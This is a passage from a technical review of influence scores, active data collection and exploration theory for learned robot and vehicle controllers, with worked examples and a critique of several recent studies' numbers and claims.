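where the matrix Φ contains the recorded states and actions, x′ is the recorded next state, and the sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. With H now the Hessian of the total loss, removing the trajectory shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹∇Lₖ. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of a test error gives their first score, IF1.

The second score, IF2, continues to the controller. A *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) minimises the sum over time of xᵀQ꜀x + uᵀR꜀u, which penalises distance from the desired state and control effort. For the fitted model, the best policy is u = −Kx, and its total cost from a starting state x₀ is x₀ᵀPx₀. The matrix P solves the *Riccati equation*, which can be written as

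P = Q꜀ + KᵀR꜀K + (A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK).

In words, the cost from now on is the cost of this step plus the cost from the next state onward. A change in the parameters alters A and B, which alter P and K. To find the effect on P, let Aₘ and Bₘ be the changes in A and B when parameter m increases by one unit, and write F = A − BK and E = Aₘ − BₘK. Since K already minimises the cost, a small change in K has no first-order effect. The rate of change S of P then satisfies

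S = FᵀSF + EᵀPF + FᵀPE,

a linear equation (a *Lyapunov equation*) that standard software solves. The trace of S is the gradient of the average cost for that parameter. Repeating the calculation for each parameter gives ∇J, and IF2 is ∇LₖᵀH⁻¹∇J. Most of the work takes place once per model, after which each trajectory costs little to score.

Li and colleagues tested the scores on two simulated linear systems resembling robot arms, one with a single joint and one with two. They removed each of 30 to 50 trajectories in turn, refitted the model and compared the actual changes in prediction error and control cost with the estimates. The correlations for prediction error were 0.93 on the smaller system and 0.69 on the larger. The correlations for control cost were 0.71 and 0.64, although the paper's introduction gives a best value of 0.76. Li and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work.

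However, the target J is the cost that the fitted model predicts for its own controller, which may differ from the cost on the real machine. An example is the one-dimensional system xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + bu, where b is the strength of the brakes, with a true value of 1. The table uses the study's cost weights, 1 for the state and 0.1 for the action, and a starting state of 1.

| Fitted brake strength | Cost predicted by the model | Actual cost |
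|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.137 | 1.132 |
| 1.0 | 1.092 | 1.092 |
| 1.2 | 1.065 | 1.114 |

A trajectory that makes the brakes look 20% too strong lowers the predicted cost, so it gets a helpful IF2 score even though it raises the actual cost. Model errors in either direction raise the actual cost, so its gradient is almost zero near the correct model, and a first-order score can measure very little there. Li and colleagues compared IF2 only with changes in the predicted cost, so their correlations do not show whether it tracks the actual cost. An engineer who used IF2 to choose data could favour an optimistic model over an accurate one.

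### Tracing unsafe behaviour to demonstrations

In *IF-CPS*, Li and colleagues extend the approach to neural-network controllers cloned from demonstrations. They start from a test run in which the controller violated a safety constraint and score every demonstration τ by its responsibility:

I(τ) = −(Σₜ ωₜ∇Qₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(τ, θ̂).

The variants differ only in the target Qₜ at each step of the test run and in the weight ωₜ.

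| Variant | Target Qₜ | Weight ωₜ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Difference from the expert's action | 1/(T + 1) |
| Safety | Smoothed constraint violation | 1 |
| Trajectory | Difference from the expert's action | γᵗ |
| Propagated | Difference from the expert's action | γᵗ‖Φ(t, 0)‖ |

The safety variant writes each constraint as g(x) ≤ 0 and replaces the violation with the smooth function (1/β) log(1 + exp(βg)), which is nearly zero well inside the constraint and close to g well outside it. Its slope is one half at the limit, so the score concentrates on steps near or beyond the limit. The gradient is computed backwards from the violation to the state, then to the action that led there, and then to the controller's parameters. Since this chain covers only one action, the choice of g matters. If g for the braking car measures only whether the car has reached the obstacle, the score gives little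 weight to the decision seconds earlier that made the collision unavoidable. The stopping-distance margin, g = v²/(2b) − D, reaches zero earlier, when full braking becomes necessary.

The trajectory variant gives more weight to early steps, with γ = 0.99 in the experiments, because early errors have more time to compound. The propagated variant also accounts for the machine's dynamics. At each step, the closed-loop Jacobian ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x) describes how a small displacement of the state carries over to the next step, both directly and through the controller's reaction. Φ(t, 0) is the product of these matrices from the start to step t, and its norm is the largest factor by which a small displacement at step 0 could have grown by step t. The weight is therefore only a rough guide to sensitivity, because the damage from an error made at step t depends on how that error grows afterwards,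 which would require the product over the remaining steps.

The propagated variant also needs a known model of the dynamics. Where no reliable model exists, Li and colleagues advise using the other two. By default they scale all three scores to between 0 and 1 and average them, but they do not claim that equal weights are best. In most of their tests, the average identified deliberately corrupted demonstrations better than the standard score did.

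The estimate of H⁻¹ is also crude. The method repeatedly corrects a first guess, and the experiments used five corrections with a damping term of 0.01, which keeps H invertible. If the largest curvature is about 1, five corrections remove only about 5% of the error in the flattest directions. The data determine these directions least, and the inverse Hessian should matter most there.

### Estimating the effect on return from rollouts

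*IF-CPS* computes its scores on a fixed test run and, except in the safety variant, compares actions with an expert's. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) similarly scores robot demonstrations by their effect on validation error. Engineers usually care more about whether the controller succeeds when it runs by itself, which these errors may not reflect.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, take the expected return J(π) as the target, where a run τ has a return R(τ) of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The *performance influence* of a demonstration ξ is

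Ψ(ξ) = −∇J(π)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(ξ, θ̂).

Nobody has a formula for J, because it depends on how the world responds to the robot. But the probability of a run is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, the policy's actions and the world's responses, and only the actions depend on the policy's parameters. A standard identity from reinforcement learning then gives

∇J = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π(a′|s′)],

where the sum covers the states s′ and actions a′ in the run. The robot can estimate this average by running its policy several times, with no model of the dynamics.

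Substituting the identity into Ψ splits the score into *action influences*, each of which measures how one recorded state-action pair (s, a) changes the probability of one action that the robot took:

Ψₐ = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a),

where ℓ is the imitation loss on the pair. For each run, Agia and colleagues add the action influences over all combinations of recorded and executed actions, multiply the sum by R(τ)/T, where T is the number of steps, and average over the runs. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it did so for the actions in failed runs. Engineers can then remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations or add the highest-scoring ones from a separate pool. *ATHENA* (2026) applies the same closed-loop principle to a large model that turns images and language into robot actions.

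The estimate is noisy when there are few runs. Agia and colleagues point out that selection requires only a correct ranking of helpful and harmful demonstrations, which takes fewer runs than accurate scores. The ranking settled after 25 to 50 runs on two simulated manipulation tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder two-arm task.

Rare accidents would need many more test runs. If a controller fails once in a thousand runs, a hundred runs contain no failure about 90% of the time. All the returns are then equal, and in theory they carry no information, because the gradients of log π average to zero over the policy's own actions. In practice, the approximations in *CUPID* can still give useful rankings. On one real robot task, the method improved the policy even though every test run had failed. But runs without any failure cannot show which demonstrations cause failures. An engineer could make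 failures common by starting the runs in dangerous states, but the scores would then apply to those states and not to ordinary operation.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, reduce the noise in a related way for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They replace the return of the whole run with the *advantage* of each action, an estimate of how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that state. This estimate can be wrong, and in their experiments the records that most harmed learning typically had inaccurate advantages, such as positive values for bad actions.

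### Scoring an example that nobody has collected

All these formulas contain ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on the example, and computing it requires the example's outcome. In the linear braking model, a new sample at φ changes the prediction at q by

c(q, φ) r / (v(φ) + σ²),

where c and v are the covariance and variance from the uncertainty formulas, and r is the difference between the recorded outcome and the prediction. An engineer can calculate everything except r before sending out the car. If the brakes grip better than predicted, the sample moves the estimate one way, and if they grip worse, the other way. For a cloned controller, the missing outcome is the expert's action. *Attribution*, which explains a controller by data it has already used, does not face this problem, but *acquisition*, the choice of what to record next, does. Both the linear-quadratic study and *CUPID* leave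 the active guidance of data collection to future work.

One solution is to record data first and choose from it afterwards. *CUPID* scores demonstrations from a pool that the policy has not trained on, as if each were added to the training set with weight 1/n. Garima and colleagues note that TracIn can also score examples from outside the training set, as if training had used them at the checkpoints. Choosing from recorded data saves training time, and it helps when a fleet records far more than engineers can use. It doesn't avoid the cost or risk of recording, or add situations that the pool lacks.

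Another option is to average over the outcomes that the model predicts, but taking the average directly fails. The model's own predictions imply that r is zero on average, so the expected first-order influence of every candidate is zero. The same holds for any model trained by maximum likelihood when the outcomes come from the fitted model. Averaging the square of the change avoids this cancellation. Since the model predicts a variance of v(φ) + σ² for r, the expected squared change at q is

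c(q, φ)² / (v(φ) + σ²),

which is exactly the formula for Δv(q), the reduction in variance that uncertainty-based collection uses. In this case, the two families of scores turn out to be the same. For a control target Q, the covariance c(q, φ) becomes ∇QᵀΛ⁻¹φ, so the score favours samples that reduce the uncertainty most relevant to the controller's cost. It also inherits a weakness of uncertainty scores: if the model's form is wrong, it can underestimate how large r will be and undervalue the sample.

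The third approach is to collect new data near recorded examples that scored as helpful. Koh and Liang provide a formula for how influence changes when an engineer shifts an example's input slightly:

−∇Qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂).

It could indicate which way to search from a helpful stop, for instance toward higher speed. But each additional stop nearby may add much less. In the braking example, the first hard stop moved the prediction by 1.83 units, and an identical second one would add only 0.39. The first stop may also have scored well because of noise, such as a patch of gravel that happened to offset another error, and the next stop there would not have the same benefit. A region where several independent examples score as helpful is a better choice, provided that engineers recompute the scores after each batch.

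Harmful examples can also indicate where to collect more data. In the hospital data, the three readmitted children pushed the model toward its mistake, but deleting them would have left it with data on only one child, when it needed the 20 missing records. A controller with a few misleading examples of hard braking may likewise need more examples of hard braking. An engineer cannot tell from the influence score alone whether to delete data or collect more.

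### How reliable the scores are

Engineers rarely collect or delete one example at a time, so the effect of a group matters more than that of its members. The simplest estimate adds up the individual influences. For the two identical hard stops, this gives 0.48 units, while removing both moves the prediction by 2.22. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested such sums on five real datasets by retraining without each of 1,700 groups per dataset. The groups contained between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. The sums usually understated the effect, often by a lot, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. All the models had convex losses, and the paper's theoretical analysis shows that the sums need not rank groups correctly in general. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box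 Predictions* (2019) adds a term for the interaction between examples, which improves the estimates for large groups.

The interaction also affects how many demonstrations an engineer should add. Agia and colleagues select the demonstrations with the highest individual scores. This ignores overlap, as they acknowledge, so a batch of ten could be ten versions of the same manoeuvre.

Neural networks violate the assumptions more seriously. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) stresses that the derivation requires a strictly convex loss, which has a single minimum. A deep network's loss is not convex. Koh and Liang tested a convolutional network that had not fully converged, and the estimated and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing weights. Training from a new random start can produce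 a different controller even with the same data, and this variation may hide the effect of one example.

When data is collected repeatedly, each example can also affect what is collected later, and none of these scores includes that effect. Hu and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning, an example changes the policy, which then visits different states and records different data. A hard stop may be most valuable because it allows the car to explore higher speeds safely in the next round. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each round separately, which leaves out such delayed benefits.

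Large controllers need a further approximation. *CUPID* computes its influences with *TRAK*, a 2023 method that treats the network as linear around its trained weights, compresses each gradient from d to k dimensions by random projection, and estimates the effect of leaving out an example. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error from each step. Treating the network as linear can cause an error as large as the influence itself, while the leave-one-out formula adds very little error. Projection multiplies an example's influence on an identical test point by about k/d, but reduces its influence on an unrelated test point less, multiplying it by about √(k/d). Strong compression therefore makes relevant and irrelevant examples harder to tell apart.

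As a result, TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of examples, but it can separate highly influential ones from weak ones if k is large enough. Tong and colleagues tested this on a classification model with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of influence among the relevant pairs by the 95th percentile among the unrelated pairs, so a ratio above one means clear separation. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influence, 1.42 with k at 75% of d, 0.89 at 25% and 0.42 at 10%.

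The main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples. A neural-network policy trained on a few hundred demonstrations can have many more parameters than recorded steps, and engineers compress its gradients heavily to make the calculation feasible. For such a policy, a large gap between two TRAK scores is better evidence of a difference in influence than a small gap, but engineers should confirm even a large gap by retraining with and without those examples.

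## What theory says about targeted and random collection

Even an exact score is useless if random collection would have produced an equally good controller. Several theorems show when this happens. Their conclusions differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about the system and different definitions of success.

### When random noise is enough

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, study a controller that learns while it runs. They assume linear dynamics xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ with unknown A and B, Gaussian noise w, and a known quadratic cost, as in the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). They also assume the learner starts with a controller that keeps the system stable, though it may perform poorly. The goal is low regret, defined as the total cost over T steps minus T times the average cost of the best linear controller.

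Under these assumptions, the lowest achievable regret grows as √(dᵤ²dₓT), up to logarithmic factors, where dᵤ and dₓ are the numbers of action and state variables. A simple learner achieves this rate by fitting A and B by least squares, using the controller that would be best if the fitted model were exact (*certainty equivalence*), and adding random noise to its actions. It refits the model each time the amount of data doubles, and adds less noise after each refit. Random collection here therefore means adding noise to the actions of a competent policy rather than choosing actions arbitrarily.

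Without the noise, the data would leave part of the system undetermined. Suppose a one-dimensional controller always sets u = −0.5x. Its data determine only a − 0.5b, the factor that multiplies x at each step. The systems a = 1, b = 1 and a = 1.1, b = 1.2 both give 0.5, so no amount of such data can distinguish them, although their best controllers differ.

Noise of variance σ² separates the two systems but adds about τσ² to the regret over τ steps. The squared error of the estimates falls as 1/(τσ²), so using the fitted model for another τ steps adds about 1/σ². The sum is smallest at σ² = 1/√τ, where each term equals √τ. For τ = 10,000, the noise variance is 0.01 and the regret is roughly 200. Simchowitz and Foster prove that any algorithm has regret of order √T on some system close to the given one, so no cleverer choice of actions avoids the trade-off. This refuted a conjecture that regret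 could grow as slowly as log T.

However, a rate describes only how regret grows with T and the dimensions, not the constants. Let p be the norm of the Riccati matrix P, which is the largest future cost from a state of size one under the best controller. The upper bound grows as p^5.5, while the lower bound shrinks as p⁻². For p = 10, these factors alone put the bounds about 30 million times apart. The upper bound also includes a start-up term that grows as p¹¹ and matters most in short experiments. These bounds are probably loose, but the theorem still allows that a targeted rule could halve the regret.

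### Exploring for a particular task

*Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) counts only the excess cost of the final controller, which suits cases where engineers do not care how well the machine performs while it collects data. The paper assumes a stable linear system with Gaussian noise, a limit on the average energy of the inputs, and a final cost that varies smoothly with the controller and the model.

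Low-regret methods do badly by this standard. An algorithm with regret R returns a controller whose excess cost is at least of order dᵤ²dₓ/R. With regret of order √T, the excess cost is of order 1/√T, whereas dedicated exploration achieves 1/T. After 10,000 steps, these rates give 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constants. In a linear system, random noise at full energy also achieves the 1/T rate because it excites every direction, so targeting can improve only the factor multiplying 1/T.

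That factor depends on which errors in the model harm the controller. As in the earlier brake-strength example, the first derivatives of the actual cost are zero at the correct model. The second derivatives form a matrix M, the *model-task Hessian*, which measures how quickly the cost rises as each parameter estimate moves away from the truth. For a least-squares model, the excess cost is then about

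σ² tr(MΓ⁻¹)/T,

where σ² is the noise variance and Γ is the average information that each step provides about the parameters. This is a weighted sum of epistemic variances, and the weights reflect the harm that each error does to the task.

Both M and Γ depend on the unknown system, so the algorithm, *TOPLE*, works in rounds. It starts with random noise, fits a model, computes M from that model, and plans inputs that minimise the trace. It then applies these inputs for twice as long as the previous round and refits the model. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, for large enough T, the excess cost is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best that any exploration method with the same energy budget can guarantee on systems close to the true one.

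Targeted methods often keep some randomness as a safeguard. *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (2026) adds a small random perturbation to its planned inputs because those inputs alone may leave some directions unexplored.

### How unequal parameters create the gain

A system without dynamics shows where the gain comes from. Suppose each of ten inputs reveals one parameter, and an error in parameter i has weight mᵢ in the final cost. If the collector puts a share pᵢ of its energy into input i, the excess cost is proportional to Σ mᵢ/pᵢ. Random noise of equal strength on every input gives each a tenth of the energy. The excess cost is lowest when pᵢ is proportional to √mᵢ. In the table, nine parameters have weight 1 and the weight of the tenth varies.

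| Weight of the tenth parameter | Excess cost, equal noise | Excess cost, best split | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 361 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 100,090 | 11,881 | 8.4 |

If all parameters matter equally, targeting gains nothing. If only one matters, the gain approaches ten, the number of parameters.

Dynamics can make the gain larger. In one of Wagenmaker and colleagues' examples, all directions of the state behave alike but errors in one cost more. Exploration that estimates all parameters equally well then has about dₓ times the excess cost of TOPLE. For exploration with Gaussian noise the factor is dₓ², even when the noise's strength in each direction is tuned to the task. In another example, disturbances persist in one state variable but vanish from the others after a step. Methods that minimise overall parameter error spend most of their energy on the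 other variables, because the persistent one is easy to excite. But disturbances build up in the persistent variable and cause most of the cost, so the best design spends most of its energy there. TOPLE's advantage grows without limit as the disturbances become more persistent. The predicted gains appeared in simulations of 60,000 steps, even though the competing methods planned their inputs with the true A and B.

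The same question arises when the aim is only to identify the system. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, assume that the true linear system belongs to a known, finite list of candidates. For two candidates, a matrix W describes how strongly each input pattern separates their predictions. The best input achieves a separation equal to the largest eigenvalue of W, while random noise achieves the mean eigenvalue. If one input affects the uncertain part of the system and d others drive parts that are already known, the largest eigenvalue is d + 1 times the mean. If all the eigenvalues are equal, random noise is optimal.

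The simulations followed this pattern. Targeting helped greatly when four candidates differed only in particular directions, but much less when 20 alternatives were scattered randomly around the true system. Engineers who know most of a machine's physics but are unsure of a few coefficients therefore have more to gain from targeting than those who know almost nothing.

### States that random actions do not reach

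In nonlinear systems, random noise may miss an important part of the system. *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson, 2023) extends the theory to dynamics of the form xₜ₊₁ = Aφ(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ, where the features φ are known and A is not. The paper assumes that the features are bounded and smooth in the action, that every episode can start from the same state, and that some mixture of the allowed exploration policies excites every feature. It also assumes that the cost is bounded in a suitable sense, that the controller varies smoothly with its parameters, and that those parameters have a unique best setting, though it shows how to relax the uniqueness condition. Under these assumptions, the excess cost follows the same trace formula. The paper proves a matching lower bound under some further regularity conditions.

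Their opening example has a one-dimensional state and ten narrow bumps in the dynamics, each of which acts only within 0.1 of its centre. The task is to hold the state at the centre of the first bump. Random actions almost never take the system there. Exploration that tries to learn all ten bumps reaches it, but spends most of its time on the nine irrelevant ones. Only task-driven exploration learned a good controller within the experiment.

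The gains were smaller in more realistic simulations of a drone and a car, where task-driven exploration needed roughly half as many episodes as the alternatives. For the drone, it reached an excess cost of 10 in fewer than 20 episodes, while the other methods needed more than 40. *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) proves a similar upper bound for dynamics that are also nonlinear in the unknown parameters, but only conjectures that the bound is tight.

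The type of noise also matters. *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) tested a system with two stable states. The model learned far more from planned inputs than from white noise, which changes independently at every step. Pink noise came closer to the planned inputs because it fluctuates slowly enough to push the system in one direction until it moves from one stable state to the other. A large gain over white noise may therefore be partly due to a poor choice of noise.

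Like uncertainty scores, these guarantees depend on a model of the right form. They also require a known task. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out that if engineers will choose the task later, the data must serve a range of possible tasks. This limits how narrowly they can target data collection.

### Exploring the parameters that data can reveal

Robots can have too many physical parameters to explore them all. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose *Quasi-Optimal Experimental Design* (QOED), which selects a few to explore. It uses the *Fisher information matrix* F, which measures how strongly the probability of the recorded motion would change with each parameter. QOED finds the directions in parameter space in which F is large, then picks parameters that account for those directions without duplicating one another. It kept 16 of the 119 parameters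 of a simulated humanoid.

QOED then removes information that it cannot attribute to the kept parameters alone. If k denotes the kept parameters and r the rest, the score is the trace of

Fₖₖ − Fₖᵣ Fᵣᵣ⁻¹ Fᵣₖ.

Suppose a push gives information 4 about a box's mass and 4 about its friction. The coupling between them is 3, because greater mass and greater friction slow the box in similar ways. Adjusted for the unknown friction, the information about the mass is 4 − 3²/4 = 1.75. More than half of the apparent information is lost because friction could explain the same motion.

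The theorem requires two conditions to hold for every allowed policy. First, the information about the dropped parameters must be at most η times the information about the kept ones, for some finite η. Second, the largest squared correlation between the two groups, β, must be below 1. The policy that maximises the QOED score then collects at least a fraction (1 − β)/(1 + η) of the greatest total information that any policy could collect. This fraction is 53% when η = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and it falls to zero as β approaches 1.

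However, the theorem concerns total information, not control cost, and it does not explain QOED's results. In simulation, QOED reduced the error of dynamics predictions by 35% compared with maximising total information, the objective it approximates according to the theorem. It also reduced the error by 22% compared with scoring the kept parameters without the adjustment. All three methods are designed to gather informative data, so this test does not show a gain over random collection. When a real robot arm had to identify three cubes and balance a stack of them, QOED succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 17% without the adjustment and 8% for maximising total information. Yu and colleagues describe 18 trials per method, but no whole number of successes out of 18 gives 8%, so the exact counts are unclear.

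QOED keeps the parameters it can estimate from the data, which, despite the paper's title, are not always the ones that matter for control. It accounts for the task separately, through the reward used to train the policy. Data from a car that has never braked hard contain almost no information about the tyres' grip limit, so QOED could drop that parameter even though the controller would need it in an emergency.

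### Smooth functions and sudden jumps

The theorems so far concern estimating parameters. In *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning*, Castro, Willett and Nowak (2005) study how well a learner can estimate an unknown function of d inputs from n noisy samples. They assume that the learner can sample anywhere in the unit cube and that the noise is Gaussian, and they measure error as the squared error averaged over the cube. A passive learner fixes its sampling locations in advance, while an active learner can use earlier results to choose the next location.

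For functions with smoothness α, roughly the number of derivatives that exist, the worst-case error falls as n^(−2α/(2α+d)) for both active and passive learners, where n is the number of samples and d is the input dimension. Evenly spread samples already suit these functions because detail can occur anywhere in them. Active choice therefore cannot improve the worst-case rate, though it may still reduce the constant or help with a particular function.

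The result changes for functions that are constant except for jumps at a boundary. If we divide the cube into mᵈ small cells, the boundary passes through only about mᵈ⁻¹ of them. The error comes from those cells, whose total volume is about 1/m. A passive learner must sample all mᵈ cells, so its error falls as n^(−1/d). An active learner that knew roughly where the boundary was would sample only the mᵈ⁻¹ cells near it, so its error could fall as n^(−1/(d−1)). Castro and colleagues show that no method can beat this rate in the worst case when d ≥ 2.

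Their own method spreads half its samples evenly to locate the boundary roughly, then places the other half near it. If the boundary has no sharp cusps, the error falls as n^(−1/(d−1+1/d)), up to logarithmic factors, and further rounds of refinement make the rate approach the limit. The table shows how many times more samples each approach needs to reduce the error tenfold, ignoring logarithmic factors.

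| Number of inputs | Passive | Two-step active | Active limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 215 | 100 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 147,000 | 100,000 |

Active choice removes the equivalent of one dimension. This is a large gain, but it does not make problems with many inputs easy.

### What this suggests for safe sets

A safe set also has a boundary. Whether the braking car stops in time changes abruptly at D = v²/(2b). If each test reveals only whether the car crashed, the theory and experiments on boundary sampling both support sampling near that boundary. The margin h = D − v²/(2b) changes smoothly there, so if each test measures the margin, active sampling cannot improve the worst-case rate for learning h everywhere. An engineer who needs h only near zero still has reason to sample there, because the theorem concerns error averaged over the whole range.

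The analogy is limited because a real car cannot start a test in an arbitrary state, and a test just outside the safe set may destroy the car. A crash also shows only that one controller failed from that state, while the maximal safe set depends on whether any controller could have succeeded. Finally, average squared error treats labelling a dangerous state safe the same as labelling a safe state dangerous, although only the first mistake can cause a crash.

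The first round of sampling may also miss part of the boundary, which Castro and colleagues identify as the critical risk of their method. Suppose an isolated unsafe pocket fills 0.1% of the operating range and the budget is 1,000 samples. The first step spreads 500 samples evenly and misses the pocket 61% of the time. When it does, the second step concentrates on boundaries found elsewhere. Spreading all 1,000 samples evenly would miss the pocket only 37% of the time. The method uses several shifted grids to avoid overlooking a boundary that lines up with the cells, but this does not help if no sample lands in the pocket. Missing the pocket would add little to the average error because it is small.

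### Average cost and rare failures

Theorems about regret or excess cost also fail to distinguish frequent small errors from rare large ones. Simchowitz and Foster's regret adds up quadratic costs and places no limit on the state. A controller that is always 1 metre off its target has the same average squared error as one that is 100 metres off once in 10,000 steps and on target otherwise, but only the second would hit a wall 10 metres from the target.

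In these theorems, a guarantee that holds "with probability 1 − δ" limits the chance that the collected data will produce a controller with a high average cost, not the chance that the controller will crash. TOPLE's guarantee also does not cover crashes during exploration, and preventing those requires separate safety constraints.

Targeting can make rare failures worse. Suppose one parameter governs routine driving and another governs an emergency that occurs in one run out of 10,000. If errors in the two parameters do equal harm when they matter, their weights in the average cost are 1 and 0.0001. The split that minimizes average cost then devotes about 1% of the effort to the emergency parameter, whereas equal random noise devotes 50%. Targeting nearly halves the average excess cost, but makes the excess cost during an emergency about 50 times higher. The best split would be equal only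 if the engineer weighted errors in an emergency 10,000 times as heavily as routine ones.

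## Experiments that remove or select data and retrain

Engineers can check influence scores directly by deleting the worst-scoring examples or keeping only the best, retraining the controller, and comparing it with one trained on all the data. This experiment can show which recorded examples help or harm the controller, but it cannot show that new recordings would help, because it uses only existing ones.

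Retraining a network on less data can change its performance regardless of which examples are removed, because it starts from new random weights and, if the number of training steps stays the same, trains on each remaining example more often. A comparison with the full dataset is therefore not enough to test the score. Engineers can allow for these effects by also retraining after deleting the same number of examples at random. In the simulations in *ATHENA*, which scores demonstrations for large robot models, random deletion also improved performance somewhat.

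### A safety filter with adjustable caution

Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, deleted training data for a safety filter on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot controls its acceleration and turning rate, which affect its distance from an obstacle only through its velocity. The barrier condition therefore includes a second derivative:

ψ = ḧ + (γ₀ + γ₁)ḣ + γ₀γ₁h ≥ 0.

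The settings γ₀ and γ₁ determine how cautious the filter is. Suppose h is the distance to an obstacle straight ahead and the robot approaches it at 1 m/s. The filter starts to brake 4 metres away if both settings are 0.5, but only 0.8 metres away if both are 2.5. Low settings make the robot slow in open space, while high ones leave less room for error.

The study builds on a 2025 method by Kim, Beard and Panagou that changes the settings as the robot moves. For each candidate pair of settings, an ensemble of three neural networks predicts a *safety loss*,

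Φ = λ₁ exp(−λ₂ψ) / (1 + β₁d² exp(−β₂(1 + cos Δθ))),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, Δθ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the obstacle, and the other symbols are design constants. The loss is large when the margin ψ is small or negative, and when the robot is close to an obstacle and heading for it. The controller rejects candidates on which the networks disagree too much or predict too much risk, then uses the least cautious of the rest. If the networks underestimate the loss, the filter may be too bold.

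Li and colleagues generated 1,500 samples in simulation, of which 236 ended in a collision or a deadlock. They then scored the training samples with TracIn, which adds up the products of gradients over saved checkpoints. As the target they took the average prediction loss on high-risk cases, meaning test points in the top quarter of safety loss. The final score is

0.7 × (influence on high-risk cases) + 0.3 × (self-influence),

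with both parts normalised first. Self-influence is the sum of η‖∇ℓ(z)‖² over the checkpoints, and is large for samples that the model finds hard to fit, such as outliers. Li and colleagues deleted the 10% of samples with the highest scores and retrained the networks.

### From prediction error to lost margin

The study's main theorem shows how errors in the predicted loss reduce the safety margin. It assumes a smooth selector, which averages the candidate settings and gives less weight to those with a high predicted loss. The proof has three steps:

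1. Suppose the predicted loss is wrong by at most ε at every state and for every setting. The selected settings then differ by at most Lₘε from those that the true loss would have produced, where Lₘ is about 1.41.
2. The margin ψ changes by at most L_ψ, about 3.8, for each unit of change in the settings.
3. The lost margin is therefore at most L_ψLₘε, or about 5.4ε.

If a controller with perfect predictions would always keep a margin of at least δ, the learned controller also stays safe as long as its prediction error ε is at most δ/5.4. For example, a model with an error of 1 everywhere would need δ to be at least 5.4. The argument is sound under its assumptions, and it gives engineers a target for prediction accuracy.

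The study's use of the theorem is less convincing. Li and colleagues calculate that the original model requires a margin of 78.3 and the retrained model 47.7. The abstract reports this 39% fall as a 39% growth in the certified safe operating set. But how much the set grew depends on how many states have margins between the two values, which the study does not report. It also does not report the margin δ that the controller with perfect predictions achieves.

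Both requirements are too large to be informative. The two settings each range from 0.5 to 2.5, so any two choices are at most 2.83 units apart. By the study's own constant, even the worst choice reduces the margin by at most 3.8 × 2.83, or about 10.7, so a robot with a margin of 47.7 would be safe with settings picked at random.

A smaller margin causes a different problem, because the models' errors may be too large for the theorem to apply. For δ = 10, the study reports a probability of at least 0.74 that the original model keeps the robot safe, and at least 0.93 for the retrained one. The theorem requires the error to be at most 1.9 everywhere, but the retrained model's root-mean-square error (RMSE) on the test data was 2.83, so its largest error was at least that big. If the RMSE measures error in the predicted safety loss, neither model meets the requirement. The experiments also seem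 to have used the original selector, which picks the boldest setting that passes the risk checks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover that selector.

### Lower error from an unexplained sample

The retrained models nevertheless had much lower errors than the original.

| Share deleted | Training samples | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,050 | 4.39 |
| 5% | 698 | 2.94 |
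| 10% | 661 | 2.83 |
| 15% | 625 | 2.82 |
| 20% | 588 | 2.93 |

The sample counts do not fit the stated percentages. Deleting 10% of 1,050 samples leaves 945, but the study reports 661. All four smaller counts fit a starting set of about 735, which is 70% of 1,050. The study used a 70/30 split between training and test data, so someone may have applied the split a second time by mistake. The retrained models would then have lost 315 samples for reasons unrelated to influence, and if the second split also produced a new test set, the errors in the table would not be comparable.

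The errors add to this doubt, because nearly all the improvement appeared after deleting 5% of the samples, and deleting up to four times as many changed little. A few very bad samples could explain this, but so could any other difference between the original model and the four retrained ones. Retraining on all 735 samples, or on 661 chosen at random, would help distinguish these explanations. The study does not report either test, or the spread over repeated training runs.

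Li and colleagues also appear to have used test data to choose what to delete. They scored the training samples by their effect on 68 high-risk test points, then reported the error on the test set. If they used the same points for both, the deletion fitted the training set to those points, and the error on new cases could be higher than the reported error. A third set of data, used only for scoring, would have avoided this.

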